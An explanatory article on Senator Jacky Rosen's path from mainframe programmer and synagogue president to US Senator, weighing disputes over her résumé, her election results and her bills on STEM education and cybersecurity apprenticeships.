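# Jacky Rosen's career from computer programmer to US Senator for Nevada

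## Education, programming work and synagogue leadership before politics

Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, has represented Nevada in the US Senate since January 2019. From 2017 to 2019 she sat in the House of Representatives for Nevada's 3rd congressional district, a competitive seat in the southern Las Vegas area.

Rosen first ran for office at 58, after a career in business software and many years of volunteering at her synagogue. The Office of Senator Jacky Rosen's *Meet Jacky* page describes her as the only former computer programmer in the Senate. What she programmed, for whom, and how much of it can be documented are relevant because she later wrote bills on computing education, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence.

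### Two degrees

Rosen grew up in the Chicago suburbs and chose the University of Minnesota for its psychology department, thinking she might become a researcher. *Jacky Rosen*, Messerly's 2018 profile for the news site The Nevada Independent, describes how psychology projects often took her to the mathematics department, where she decided to try a class in BASIC, a programming language designed for beginners. She loved it and compared it to solving puzzles. But she was already in her third year, so she finished her psychology degree in 1979 while taking more programming classes. In *Congressional candidate Jacky Rosen a newcomer, unknown to most Southern Nevadans*, a Las Vegas Review-Journal article from her first campaign in 2016, she also said she hadn't switched majors because few universities offered computing degrees in the 1970s.

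"I'm actually a dinosaur," Rosen said in Jewish Journal's *From synagogue president to member of Congress* (2017), recalling that she started in the days of the card deck. At the time, programmers punched their code onto paper cards, about one line per card, and fed the stack into a computer.

Rosen earned her second degree in 1985, when she was already working as a programmer. It was a two-year associate degree in computing and information technology from Clark County Community College, now the College of Southern Nevada. The degree was in applied science, which prepares students for a job. So her formal training in computing was fairly short, and she learned much of the trade at work.

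### Programming for an airline hangar, a bank and a gas company

After graduating, Rosen followed her parents to Las Vegas and found a programming job at Summa Corporation, the holding company for Howard Hughes's businesses. She helped design, write and maintain a system that tracked aircraft maintenance and spare parts. She told Messerly that she practically lived with the mechanics at the Hughes Terminal for a couple of months to learn what they did. She had to understand airworthiness directives (the aviation regulator's orders to fix known defects) and service bulletins (manufacturers' notices about upkeep). Her team then designed a database and the screens through which the mechanics would use it.

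Software of this sort keeps detailed records. When a mechanic takes a part off the shelf, somebody enters that on a screen, and the program lowers the stock count and records the cost. At the end of each month, quarter and year, the inventory has to agree with the company's accounts. Most of the difficulty is in finding out how people really do their jobs and then keeping the inventory and the accounts in agreement. Rosen calls herself a systems analyst as well as a programmer. A systems analyst studies an organisation's work and decides what the software should do before anyone writes it, which is what she did during the months at the terminal.

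She can still name the tools she used, which Messerly lists as COBOL, Assembler, CICS, IDMS, PL/I, DB2 and ADABAS. COBOL, short for common business oriented language, is the best known. Grace Hopper, a US Navy officer and programming pioneer, helped create it, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) noted that people still use it. Its commands resemble plain English, and businesses adopted it for payrolls, bills and accounts. Assembler and PL/I are also programming languages. The other four are software that programs work with. DB2, for example, is IBM's database system, which stores information in tables and lets a program retrieve records such as every customer with an overdue bill. CICS lets many people at separate terminals work on the same data at once. Anyone who knew these tools in the 1980s was working on mainframes, the large central computers on which banks and utilities ran their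 daily business.

When the Hughes heirs sold off the hotels and the aircraft division in the late 1980s, Rosen chose to stay in Las Vegas and moved to Citibank. In the fraud and customer service division, she maintained the bank's internal systems, wrote new code and taught employees how to use it. The profiles include no further detail about her work, and it is unknown whether she ever designed a way to catch fraud, so it would be a stretch to treat the job as early experience in cybersecurity.

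Her last employer was Southwest Gas, a utility, where by her account she moved from applications programming to systems programming and then to database administration. An applications programmer writes the programs that staff use directly, such as one for billing. A systems programmer maintains the underlying software those programs depend on, and a database administrator is responsible for the stored data, including who can access it and whether the company can recover it after a failure. The last two jobs are more technical, and a mistake in either can stop everyone else's work.

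She also worked mostly with men, who joked that she was Snow White and they were the seven dwarves, though she told Messerly that they respected her because code either works or it doesn't, and "you're as good as your code". In Roll Call's *Take Five* (2017), an interview from her first year in Congress, she said the experience had taught her to walk into meetings with her arguments ready, because she knew she would be grilled. She added that people with technical training look at "systems as a whole", and that this guided how she read legislation. This is a politician's account of her own strengths, but it fits the work she had done.

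Accounts of when Rosen worked at Southwest Gas conflict. The company confirmed that it employed her as a programmer from April 1990 to January 1991, the Las Vegas Sun (2018) reported. Other accounts give 1990 to 1993, which would end the job in the year her campaign said she began consulting. Messerly places the start of the consulting after the birth of Rosen's daughter in 1995. The company's dates deserve the most weight because they come from the employer, but they leave at least two years without a named job, and nine months seems very little time to rise through three technical roles. She may have kept working there under another arrangement, but nobody has published anything that would settle the question.

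Accounts of Rosen's time as a cocktail waitress at Caesars Palace also differ. Messerly says she worked there for a single summer during college, while visiting her parents. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, she took the job after moving to the city, because Summa paid her only $12,000 in her first year. Her Senate office lists it among the jobs that helped her pay for higher education. The disagreement matters little for her claim that she waited tables through college, because she also worked at an ice-cream counter and a pub in Minneapolis.

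### The 2018 dispute over whether she "built a business"

None of this attracted much attention until 2018, when Rosen challenged the Republican senator Dean Heller for his seat. She had told interviewers that she had "built a business", but on July 9 the Reno Gazette-Journal reported that it could find no state or local licence for one. *No records of the small business Senate candidate Jacky Rosen claims she* (2018), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air, reproduces the main passages of the story. Her campaign told the newspaper, without supplying documents, that she had worked alone from 1993 to 2002, under no business name, for two main clients. It said she had updated customer service software for Southwest Gas and written a new billing system for Radiology Specialists, a group of doctors in which her husband was a partner.

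State officials said that before 2003 a one-person consultancy with no employees did not need a state licence, and Rosen had stopped consulting by then. The city of Henderson, where she worked, did require one, but the lack of a licence on file does not show whether she applied. A city spokesman said Henderson destroys such records a year after a business closes or fails to renew, so any licence record of hers would have been gone by 2018. Rosen's campaign said she believed she had filed the right forms and had not kept copies for two decades. Southwest Gas could not help because it keeps contracts of that kind for only seven years, and reporters could not reach Radiology Specialists.

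The conservative Daily Caller had asked the Nevada secretary of state for any sole-proprietor registration or exemption in Rosen's name between 1995 and 2005, and the office replied that it had none. Legal Insurrection's *Nevada has No Paperwork on Democrat Senate Candidate Jacky Rosen’s Business* (2018) treated this as further evidence that the business had not existed. If the state officials described the old rules correctly, though, one would expect no records for a sole proprietor who had no employees and closed in 2002.

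Republicans still attacked Rosen over the business. One of Heller's ads called it "imaginary", and in August the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's campaign arm for Senate races, ran a television ad with her face on a slowly deflating yellow balloon. The Nevada Independent's *Rosen dismisses NRSC ad targeting her consulting business as a 'spineless' attack* (2018) quotes a committee spokesman complaining that she had not produced "a shred of evidence" that the business had a name, a licence or any employees. Snyder's *NRSC up with second ad attacking Rosen's resume* describes another ad that showed her drawn on an Etch-A-Sketch and called her résumé sketchy.

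The better criticism, which did not depend on paperwork, came from the columnist Victor Joecks. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Rosen can’t keep her resume straight* (2018), he proposed asking whether anything would be left to sell if the owner left. By that standard, Rosen did honest contract work for two clients, her old employer and her husband's practice, but built nothing she could sell. Hot Air added that two software projects hardly sound like nine years of full-time work.

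When voters asked Rosen about it on the campaign trail, she answered, "I was a 1099 consultant." The term means an independent contractor, because American clients use tax Form 1099 to report payments to people who are not their employees. The answer immediately satisfied at least one questioner, a 74-year-old woman at a senior centre in Winnemucca. In a television ad that The Nevada Independent covered in *Rosen responds to attacks over independent consulting work, computing degree*, Rosen referred to "my own independent consulting business" but no longer claimed to have built a business.

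That wording is about right. Self-employment is a business in the ordinary legal and tax sense, and nobody showed that the consulting never happened. But "built a business" suggests staff, premises or at least a business name, and she had none of these. How much consulting she did and what she earned from it is unknown. Voteview's *ROSEN, Jacklyn Sheryl (1957-)* reproduces her entry in the official Biographical Directory of Congress, which still describes her as a "computer software developer; business owner".

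Heller was open to similar criticism. The Las Vegas Sun reported that he had no business licence for his hay farm, which had brought in at least $169,000 between 2011 and 2016, and that he had spent 12 years as secretary of state, in charge of Nevada's business records. State officials concluded that he had not needed a licence but should have filed for an exemption every year.

The attack on her education was weaker. In a 2017 C-SPAN interview, Rosen mentioned her degree in psychology, then said "and in computers, I actually learned how to" before breaking off and describing herself as a programmer and systems analyst by trade. Heller's ad cut the clip off at "computers" and claimed she had made the degree up, the Nevada Appeal reported. Her campaign then produced the transcript of her 1985 associate degree, and the college confirmed it, according to the Associated Press (2018).

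Heller's spokesman asked why this had taken 42 days, which was a fair question. Rosen had weakened her own case, because the biography on her House website, *Congresswoman Jacky Rosen (NV-03)*, listed only the Minnesota degree. The Atlantic had also had to correct an article that said she earned a computer science degree as an undergraduate. Joecks maintained that she had still misled people by saying the computing degree was from Minnesota. But her unedited sentence is muddled and changes direction halfway, and she did hold a degree in computing. The Las Vegas Sun editorial *Falsely besmirching Rosen does nothing but distract from the issues* called the accusations debunked. That was correct about the degree but too generous about the consulting, because no document could settle the argument over the word "built".

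### Congregation Ner Tamid

Rosen left paid work to care for her parents and parents-in-law as their health failed. She also volunteered at Congregation Ner Tamid in Henderson, where she sat on the board on and off for two decades and at various times ran membership, youth education and administration. The congregation began in 1974 as the first Reform synagogue in Las Vegas, according to UNLV Special Collections and Archives' *Congregation Ner Tamid roundtable oral history interview* (2016), and by Rosen's time it served more than 600 families.

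As one of her tasks there, Rosen helped convert the synagogue's computers for the year 2000. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so "00" could mean 1900, and a program that calculated someone's age or a payment date might make serious errors. Fixing this meant finding every place where a program or file relied on two-digit years. This was familiar work for a COBOL programmer, and it is the clearest example of Rosen using her professional skills in her community work.

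Rosen became president of Ner Tamid in 2013 for a three-year term, having put off the job while caring for relatives. A synagogue president runs the institution so that the rabbi can lead the congregation, and Rosen oversaw finances, staff, contracts and building projects. According to The Forward's *Will Jacky Rosen's Stint As Synagogue President Make Her A Better Senator?*, the synagogue eliminated its executive director position during her term and she reorganized the staff accordingly. Ruth Adar, a former assistant rabbi, said Rosen "kept everybody calm" and credited her with steady advice on money after the 2008 crash left many members in financial ruin.

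Her most visible achievement as president was a field of solar panels. A photograph by Marcus (2014) shows her at its unveiling in January 2014 with an oversized, ripped-up power bill. The $1.6 million project was a partnership between the synagogue, the utility NV Energy and the installer Hamilton Solar, whose director of business development expected the panels to supply about 75 percent of the temple's electricity. Her House office later wrote that she had helped cut the synagogue's energy bills by 70 percent. A later version of her biography, on POPVOX's *Sen. Jacky Rosen* page, says "up to 70 percent". The rabbi, Sanford Akselrad, a friend of Rosen's, put the savings at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The exact saving is uncertain because the installer's figure was a forecast and the others come from Rosen's staff and Akselrad, but the figures are consistent with one another.

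Rosen has said that running the synagogue taught her to listen, and she tends to mention that work before programming when she explains how she entered public life. Her term there ended in June 2016, five months after she began running for Congress at the request of Nevada's Harry Reid, then the Senate Democratic leader.

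## Three elections and one term in the House

Rosen began the first of her three campaigns in January 2016. She won all three, two of them by less than two percentage points.

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | US House, Nevada's 3rd district | US Senate | US Senate |
| Republican opponent | Danny Tarkanian | Dean Heller | Sam Brown |
| Votes for Rosen | 146,869 | 490,071 | 701,105 |
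| Votes for opponent | 142,926 | 441,202 | 677,046 |
| All votes cast | 310,963 | 972,132 | 1,464,728 |
| Rosen's lead in votes | 3,943 | 48,869 | 24,059 |
| Rosen's lead in points | 1.27 | 5.03 | 1.64 |
| Donald Trump on the same ballot | Won the district by about 1 point | Not on the ballot | Won the state by 3.10 points |

The Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives publishes the 2024 totals in the official returns, and the 2018 totals also match the official count. For 2016, Ballotpedia's *Nevada's 3rd Congressional District election, 2016* credits its figures to the Nevada secretary of state. The leads in points are differences between shares of all votes cast. In the Senate races, those votes include ones for "None of These Candidates", an option on Nevada's ballots for statewide offices. Rosen won a majority only in 2018.

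### How Reid found her

In late 2015 Harry Reid needed a Democrat to run in Nevada's 3rd district. Joe Heck, the Republican incumbent, was giving up the seat to run for the Senate, where Reid was retiring. The district covered Summerlin, Henderson and the southwest of the Las Vegas area, and only one Democrat had held it in its 14 years.

Better-known people turned the party down. Messerly names Ross Miller, a former secretary of state; Aaron Ford, the Democratic leader in the state Senate; and Heather Murren, who co-founded the Nevada Cancer Institute. Elissa Cadish, a District Court judge, thought of Rosen while trying to think of anyone Reid might have missed. Rosen had been her bridesmaid and was president of her synagogue. Cadish gave Reid the name, and somebody called Rosen to ask whether she would speak to the senator about running for Congress. Rosen later joked that she had wondered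 if the call was fake.

Reid's pitch to Rosen focused on constituent services, the help a congressional office gives people with problems such as a delayed benefit or a lost passport application. He told her stories about Nevadans he had helped over the years. Rosen told the news site Jewish Insider in 2017 that this was the part of the job that "spoke to me". She worried that she wasn't qualified, but Shelley Berkley, a former congresswoman who belonged to the same synagogue, assured her that she was.

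Cadish knew Rosen as a friend and as the head of a large congregation, and none of these accounts suggests that Reid was looking for a programmer. Rosen guessed that the party wanted a woman with varied experience who had raised a family, worked in Nevada and might be willing to take a chance. Her technical career was part of that experience, but probably a small part of her appeal.

### 2016: Danny Tarkanian

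Rosen first had to win a six-way Democratic primary. One of her rivals, Jesse Sbaih, a Jordanian-born Muslim lawyer, had shown interest in the seat long before she did. He said Reid had told him a Muslim could not win it, which Reid strongly denied. Rosen kept her distance from the argument. Reid put his fundraising operation behind her, according to The Forward's *Jacky Rosen Wins Democratic Congressional Primary in Nevada Swing District*, and she won with about 62 percent of some 23,000 votes. Sbaih came second with 13 percent.

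Her Republican opponent, Danny Tarkanian, was a businessman and the son of a famous Las Vegas basketball coach. He had never held office either, so neither candidate had a voting record to attack. Reid had picked Rosen to run, and Republicans focused on that, calling her his "handpicked candidate". One group ran an ad showing Rosen as a marionette dancing on stacks of dollar bills. Outside groups spent more than $15 million on the race, more than on any other House contest that year except one in Pennsylvania.

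The result was so close that news organisations did not call it until early the next morning. Two minor candidates together took 21,168 votes, more than five times Rosen's lead. With a margin that small, Reid's money could have decided the election, but so could almost any other factor.

### The House term, 2017 to 2019

Rosen took office in January 2017 and announced her run for the Senate on July 5 of that year. She sat on two House committees. She joined the Armed Services subcommittees on military personnel and on tactical air and land forces. She also served on Science, Space and Technology, which was closer to her earlier work as a programmer, and joined its subcommittees on energy and on research and technology.

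She was also one of 24 Democrats in the Problem Solvers Caucus, which keeps its parties equal in number by having members join in pairs, one Democrat and one Republican. Rosen liked to compare this rule to Noah's Ark. The caucus takes a position only if 75 percent of its members agree, so every position needs support from both parties. Members also promise not to use what they hear in meetings against one another. During her term the caucus proposed a compromise on immigration, a fix to the Affordable Care Act (the 2010 health insurance law) and changes to House rules. Rosen said the work resembled programming, because both involved taking a problem apart and putting it back together.

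Rosen described herself to Jewish Insider as "really a centrist", and her votes mostly support this description. Messerly put her in the top 10 percent of House members for voting against their own party. In 2018 she was one of three House Democrats who voted to make a set of individual tax cuts permanent. But she also backed a $15 minimum wage and a ban on the sale of assault weapons, positions that some moderate Democrats were slow to accept.

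To judge the rest of her record, readers need to distinguish a bill's sponsor, the member who introduces it, from its cosponsors, the members who sign on to support it. A cosponsor may have helped write the bill or may only have added a name. A companion bill is a matching bill in the other chamber. Both chambers must pass the same text before it can go to the president, so supporters often introduce companion bills to get the House and Senate working on a proposal at the same time.

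By October 2018, 21 months into her term, Rosen had sponsored 25 pieces of legislation and cosponsored 457. Heller had sponsored 484 and cosponsored 1,503 since entering Congress in 2007. Per month, Rosen had sponsored about a third as much legislation as Heller and cosponsored about twice as much. The comparison is rough because Heller had spent most of those years in the Senate, where members tend to introduce more bills each.

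Heller ran ads in August and October 2018 saying that Rosen had accomplished "zero" in the House before she announced her Senate campaign. Rosen's campaign replied that the House had passed several bills she cosponsored in that time. This was a fairly weak answer, since a cosponsor may have to do very little. But Heller was judging her on six months in a House controlled by Republicans, and the majority decides which bills committees take up and which reach the floor. A new Democrat could hardly expect to get a bill of her own through that quickly.

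During Rosen's term, the House passed two of her bills on education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as one measure, the Building Blocks of STEM Act. Several of her amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense law, became law in 2017 and 2018. Junior members often get provisions enacted this way because Congress passes the defense law every year and can include small provisions in it. Presidents sign few freestanding bills by first-term members of the minority.

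Rosen also listed eight cosponsored bills that had become law and 50 that had passed the House. She had introduced a bill to train retiring service members for solar energy jobs and started a task force on palliative care, which she connected to her mother's death from lung cancer. Messerly judged her record roughly comparable to those of other first-term members, if not more prolific. That seems fair, and "zero" is inaccurate, although little that Rosen wrote had become law.

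### 2018: Dean Heller

Rosen had intended to run for re-election to the House, but Reid and other senior Democrats persuaded her that someone who had won the 3rd district could win the state. Heller looked beatable because he was the only Republican senator up for election that year in a state Hillary Clinton had carried in 2016.

The Las Vegas Sun reported that Tarkanian was challenging Heller in the Republican primary until March 2018, when Trump publicly asked him to step aside. Tarkanian then ran for the House seat that Rosen was leaving. The Sun also quoted the historian Michael Green, who said Reid's support for Rosen "shouldn't be overlooked". Reid had retired by then, but he had won seven federal elections in a row and backed other successful candidates.

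Health care was the central issue. Heller had voted in 2017 to repeal the Affordable Care Act, after Trump warned him that he could lose his seat if he didn't. Rosen had voted against repeal in the House and attacked Heller for his vote throughout the campaign. She wanted to let people buy into Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, but did not support replacing private insurance with a single government plan. In the last weeks, Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court also became a major issue, and Heller's opponents campaigned against his support for Kavanaugh.

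Republicans linked Rosen to Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House, and called her a "Vegas congresswoman" to put off voters in the rest of the state. They also criticised her for visiting the Mexican border when the House voted on benefits for veterans exposed to Agent Orange, a toxic defoliant used in the Vietnam War. The bill was certain to pass, and Rosen said she had gone to look into the separation of migrant families. Trump nicknamed her "Wacky Jacky", though her critics usually called her boring and inexperienced.

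Rosen's programming past was more prominent in this campaign than in the other two. She often spoke in ads and at events about being a woman in a male-dominated field, and Republican attacks on her consulting business and computing degree kept the subject in the news. But she used it mainly to introduce herself, and technology policy was not one of the main issues between her and Heller. She also talked constantly about waiting tables and caring for her parents, and she usually opened by asking voters, "What keeps you up at night?"

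Rosen won by the widest margin of her career. Of Nevada's 17 counties and county-level jurisdictions, she carried only the two largest, Clark, which includes Las Vegas, and Washoe, which includes Reno. She won Clark County by more than 92,000 votes and lost the rest of the state combined by more than 43,000. Heller was the only Republican senator to lose that year. The Nevada Independent (2018) photographed her holding hands with Cadish, who had just won a seat on the Nevada Supreme Court, at her victory speech in Caesars Palace, where Rosen had once served cocktails.

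### 2024: Sam Brown

Her opponent six years later was Sam Brown, a retired Army captain who had been badly wounded in Afghanistan and had moved to Nevada from Texas in 2018. In *A pivotal Nevada Senate race is unusually quiet for the battleground state*, Riccardi and Yamat (2024) called the contest sleepy by local standards and introduced Rosen as a former computer programmer and synagogue president. But by then she had a Senate record to run on, and her first career seems to have been little more than a biographical detail.

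Rosen campaigned mostly on abortion rights. One ad said Brown would "take away abortion rights in Nevada". The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated it half-true because it left out context, according to the Las Vegas television station KTNV (2024). Brown had shifted his position on abortion. PolitiFact gave a rating of mostly false to a conservative group's ad that accused Rosen of raising taxes on people earning under $75,000.

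Rosen could afford to repeat her message because she had raised more than $27 million by late May 2024. The Washington Times (2024) wrote that she used a "dominant cash advantage" to attack Brown over abortion and his recent arrival in the state. ABC News' *Democratic US Sen. Jacky Rosen is reelected in Nevada, securing battleground seat* gives similar reasons for her victory, adding that she presented herself as nonideological. Catherine Cortez Masto, Nevada's other Democratic senator, had won with the same approach in 2022. These explanations are plausible, but they cannot show how many votes Rosen's tactics won her. The race was closer than the polls had projected, according to The Nevada Independent's *Rosen wins re-election, fending off Brown in Nevada's tight U.S. Senate race*.

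The vote counts provide firmer evidence. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, lost Nevada by 46,008 votes on the same day. Rosen received 4,092 fewer votes than Harris, but Brown received 74,159 fewer than Trump. There were 20,112 fewer votes for senator than for president, and minor candidates and "None of These Candidates" took 58,139 more votes in the Senate race than in the presidential one. Those two figures account for Rosen and Brown's combined shortfall.

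These are net figures, so they don't show how individuals voted. Some people probably voted for both Trump and Rosen, while some Harris voters didn't vote for Rosen. But the simplest explanation is that many Trump voters didn't vote for Brown, and most of them didn't vote for Rosen either.

ABC News' *Why AP called the Nevada Senate race for Jacky Rosen* attributes her win to her strength in Clark and Washoe counties. She carried Clark by 7.3 points and Washoe by 5.8, while Harris carried them by 2.6 and 1.0. These margins don't explain why Rosen outperformed Harris, since a margin also widens when the Republican vote falls.

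Other Republicans in Nevada also fell short of Trump. Their four House candidates received 692,714 votes, 58,491 fewer than Trump, and Democrats won three of the four seats, including Rosen's old one. The comparison is imperfect because fewer people voted in the House races and no Democrat ran in the 2nd district. Still, Brown shared most of his weakness with his party. He ran 15,668 votes behind the House Republicans, and this smaller gap is a better guide to how many votes he may have lost because of Rosen's campaign, her money and his own faults. Even if Brown had matched their total without taking any votes from Rosen, he would have lost by 8,391.

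## Committee seats and bills on computing education and cybersecurity

Rosen won election to the Senate in 2018. The Senate sends each new bill to the committee that handles its subject, and the committee can rewrite it, approve it or ignore it. Most bills never leave committee. Committee members also question the officials who carry out existing laws.

Rosen has served on seven committees and now sits on four of them.

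| Committee | Rosen's membership | What it covers on technology |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Since 2019 | The internet, telecommunications, science, consumer protection |
| Small Business and Entrepreneurship | Since before 2021 | Federal help for start-ups and small firms |
| Armed Services | Since 2021 | Military cyber forces and the yearly defense law |
| Foreign Relations | Since January 2025 | Arms sales, treaties and cooperation with allies |
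| Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | From 2019, ended by January 2025 | STEM teaching, job training and apprenticeships |
| Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | From 2019, ended by January 2025 | Oversight of federal agencies |
| Special Committee on Aging | From before 2021, ended by January 2025 | Very little |

The U.S. Senate's *Committee Assignments of the 119th Congress* lists Rosen's current seats. The Democratic list of 7 January 2025, in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 17* (2025), does not include her on the last three committees in the table. She once held six seats at the same time, more than any other Democratic senator, according to her office's *Rosen Announces Appointment to Senate Armed Services Committee*.

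Rosen has served throughout her Senate career on the Commerce Committee, the closest match to her earlier work as a computer programmer. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Jacky Rosen announces Senate subcommittee assignments* reported that she joined its subcommittees on aviation, the internet and consumer protection in February 2019. She later became the first chair of a new subcommittee on tourism, trade and export promotion, and kept the post in the 2023–2024 Congress. The subcommittee dealt mostly with travel, which matters a great deal to Las Vegas, but it also oversaw the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to her office's *Rosen Named Chair of Commerce Subcommittee on Tourism, Trade, and Export Promotion*. The bureau controls exports of sensitive American technology.

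Rosen is the ranking member, or senior member from the minority party, of the Armed Services Committee's Cybersecurity subcommittee. According to Breaking Defense's *Who's Who in Defense* (2025), the subcommittee handles policy and programmes for the Defense Department's cyber forces. A ranking member can press witnesses and negotiate over the text of the defense bill, but the chair decides which hearings to hold. In 2025 Rosen led the questioning of William Hartman, acting head of US Cyber Command, about how he could build a cyber workforce during hiring freezes and cuts. Hartman acknowledged the difficulty and said the command's modernisation was still on track. Breaking Defense also credits Rosen with getting cybersecurity added to the Abraham Accords, the agreements between Israel and several Arab states, which now fall within her work on the Foreign Relations Committee.

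Rosen's committee position will probably improve in January 2027. Democrats won a 56–44 majority in November 2026 (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*), so they will chair the committees. Rosen backed Chuck Schumer, who remained party leader, but she is not on the leadership team announced in *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (Senate Democratic Caucus, 2026). By early December, no committee list naming her for 2027 had appeared. A ranking member is often next in line to chair when the majority changes, so Rosen would be a natural choice to chair the Cybersecurity subcommittee, though departures and seniority could still move her elsewhere.

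### The "only former programmer" claim

Rosen's official biography calls her the "only former computer programmer", but her office sometimes uses different wording. Its 2026 press release, *Senators Rosen, Blackburn, Rep. Lee, Fitzpatrick Introduce Bipartisan and Bicameral Legislation*, calls her the first programmer to become a senator. Her office's *Rosen Leads the Push for Action to Protect America's Cybersecurity* combines the two descriptions as "First And Only Computer Programmer".

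Her own staff wrote all of these statements. CES, the Las Vegas technology trade show, repeated "only former computer programmer" in a speaker biography for a January 2026 panel. Speakers' offices usually supply such text, so the biography is not independent confirmation.

Calling Rosen the "first" computer programmer in the Senate is also different from calling her the "only" one. "First" is plausible because few people programmed for a living before the 1960s, but confirming it would require checking the careers of every past senator. "Only" depends on who counts as a programmer. Rosen held the job title for years, but a senator who once wrote software as an engineer might reasonably count too. The answer can also change when new members arrive, as several will in January. It is safer to call her one of the few senators with a documented career in programming.

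### The Building Blocks of STEM Act

Rosen's main law on computing education began as the two bills that the House combined and passed while she was a representative. The Senate did not pass the combined bill before that Congress ended, so it lapsed and she introduced it again as a senator.

Rosen introduced S. 737 on 11 March 2019. Its original cosponsors included Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, and Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, introduced the companion bill in the House the same day. The House passed the companion bill in July, and the Senate passed Rosen's bill in September. The House then passed Rosen's bill on 9 December, and Donald Trump signed it on 24 December, according to the White House (2019).

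Rosen's seat on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation probably helped the bill. It went to that committee, whose report on it, *Building Blocks of STEM Act* (2019), lists six cosponsors. Five of them, three Republicans and two Democrats, sat on the committee with Rosen.

The law concerns grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's scientific research. Its Discovery Research PreK-12 programme pays for studies of how to teach STEM from preschool to the end of high school. Most existing research covered children of middle-school age and older. Under the U.S. Congress' *Building Blocks of STEM Act* (2019), the NSF's director "shall consider" the ages of the children in a project when awarding these grants, to give more attention to preschool and elementary education. This is the law's firmest instruction, but it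 sets no quota, and a director could consider age and then fund much the same projects as before.

The remaining provisions are optional. NSF grants for bringing more women into STEM may pay for research on what encourages or discourages young girls, including teachers, parents, textbooks, seating arrangements and after-school activities. Grants for research on computing education may cover teacher training, mentors, summer programmes for girls and play-based computing activities. Existing law already directed the NSF to support groups underrepresented in STEM and computing, so it could probably have funded much of this anyway, and the list mostly draws attention to younger girls.

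After the committee approved the bill, the Senate removed the word "gender", which the earlier text had used repeatedly. "Gender bias" became "bias against female students", and "gender-inclusive" became "female-inclusive". Senators also removed clauses that would have let the NSF's director add topics, and they limited grant-funded discussions with guardians about girls' difficulties in computing to previously scheduled meetings on school premises. The Congressional Record's *Building Blocks of STEM Act* (2019) reproduces the December debate, in which Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the House science committee, called the Senate's changes minor. That is a reasonable description of the changes to the main provisions.

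Supporters of starting in preschool argued that later efforts miss many girls. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democrat who chaired the science committee, said that women had earned only 19 percent of undergraduate computer science degrees in 2016, and that girls as young as six were absorbing stereotypes that put them off the field. Rosen discovered programming only in college, so the case for starting this early rests more on research about children than on her own experience.

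The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, found that the NSF was spending about $160 million a year on the programmes and expected total grants to stay the same under the law. Any extra money for young children therefore had to come from other projects. A fair test of the law's effect would compare the ages covered by NSF grants before and after 2019, but the Office of Senator Jacky Rosen lists the law among her achievements without giving these figures. It is also too early to see an effect on the workforce, since a girl who was five when Trump signed the law turned 12 by the end of 2026.

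Rosen also co-founded and co-chairs the Women in STEM Caucus, which her office describes as the Senate's first bipartisan group of its kind. A caucus can publicise a cause and help members find cosponsors, but unlike a committee, it has no formal power over bills.

### The Cyber Ready Workforce Act

Rosen introduced her main bill on cybersecurity jobs, S. 4263, on 26 March 2026 with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The bill has not become law. It would fund registered apprenticeships, which combine paid work with classroom teaching and meet standards recognised by the federal or a state government.

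The U.S. Congress' *Cyber Ready Workforce Act* (2026) would have the Labor Department award competitive grants to "workforce intermediaries". These are organisations that help set up apprenticeships, such as a trade association, a college, a nonprofit or a partnership between a union and employers. Apprentices and their employers would not apply for the money directly.

A community college that won $1 million would have to spend at least $850,000 on building the apprenticeships and supporting the apprentices. It would complete the registration with the Labor Department, write a curriculum with local employers, and help those employers pay for course materials and off-site training. It could also give apprentices career advice or mentors and help with transport, housing and child care costs. It could spend up to $150,000 on promoting apprenticeships to employers and schools, recruiting groups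 such as women, minorities and veterans, and sharing materials with other intermediaries.

Each apprentice would learn on the job, take technical classes and work towards a certificate that employers recognise. The bill lists several, from CompTIA A+, a common starting point for computer support staff, to Certified Information Systems Security Professional, which is aimed at experienced specialists. It also lists "Microsoft Windows 10 Technician", an odd choice for a former programmer's bill, because Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, five months before Rosen introduced the bill. This looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, and it would do little harm because programmes could choose any other recognised certificate.

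The apprenticeships are meant to lead to jobs such as security specialist, cloud computing architect, computer programmer and computer systems analyst. Rosen gives the last two as her own former occupations. She said the bill would open up good jobs to Nevadans "regardless of whether or not they have a college degree". She had learned much of her own trade at work. This is the closest resemblance so far between her career and her legislation, but support for apprenticeships is common in both parties, and Blackburn, who had not been a programmer, sponsored the same bill.

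The case for the bill rests on a shortage of cybersecurity workers. Susie Lee, the Democrat who now represents Rosen's old House district, said that Nevada was short of nearly 4,000 cybersecurity professionals. But the Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada lawmakers lead push to build the future cybersecurity workforce* (2026) gives that figure as the number of online job postings in the state in 2025. Postings are a poor measure of a shortage because employers soon fill many of them. A better sign of demand is the Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast, also cited by the Sun, that employment of information security analysts will grow by 29 percent between 2024 and 2034.

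Greg Moody, who directs cybersecurity programmes at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told the newspaper that employers want "boots on the ground", people who can do the work as soon as they start. That is a good argument for apprenticeships over more classroom courses. Moody called the bill a "grand, noble idea", though universities like Moody's could apply for the grants.

The bill's biggest gap is that it sets no funding amount, authorising only "such sums as may be necessary". Even if it passed, Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending law, and until then nobody could say how many people it would train.

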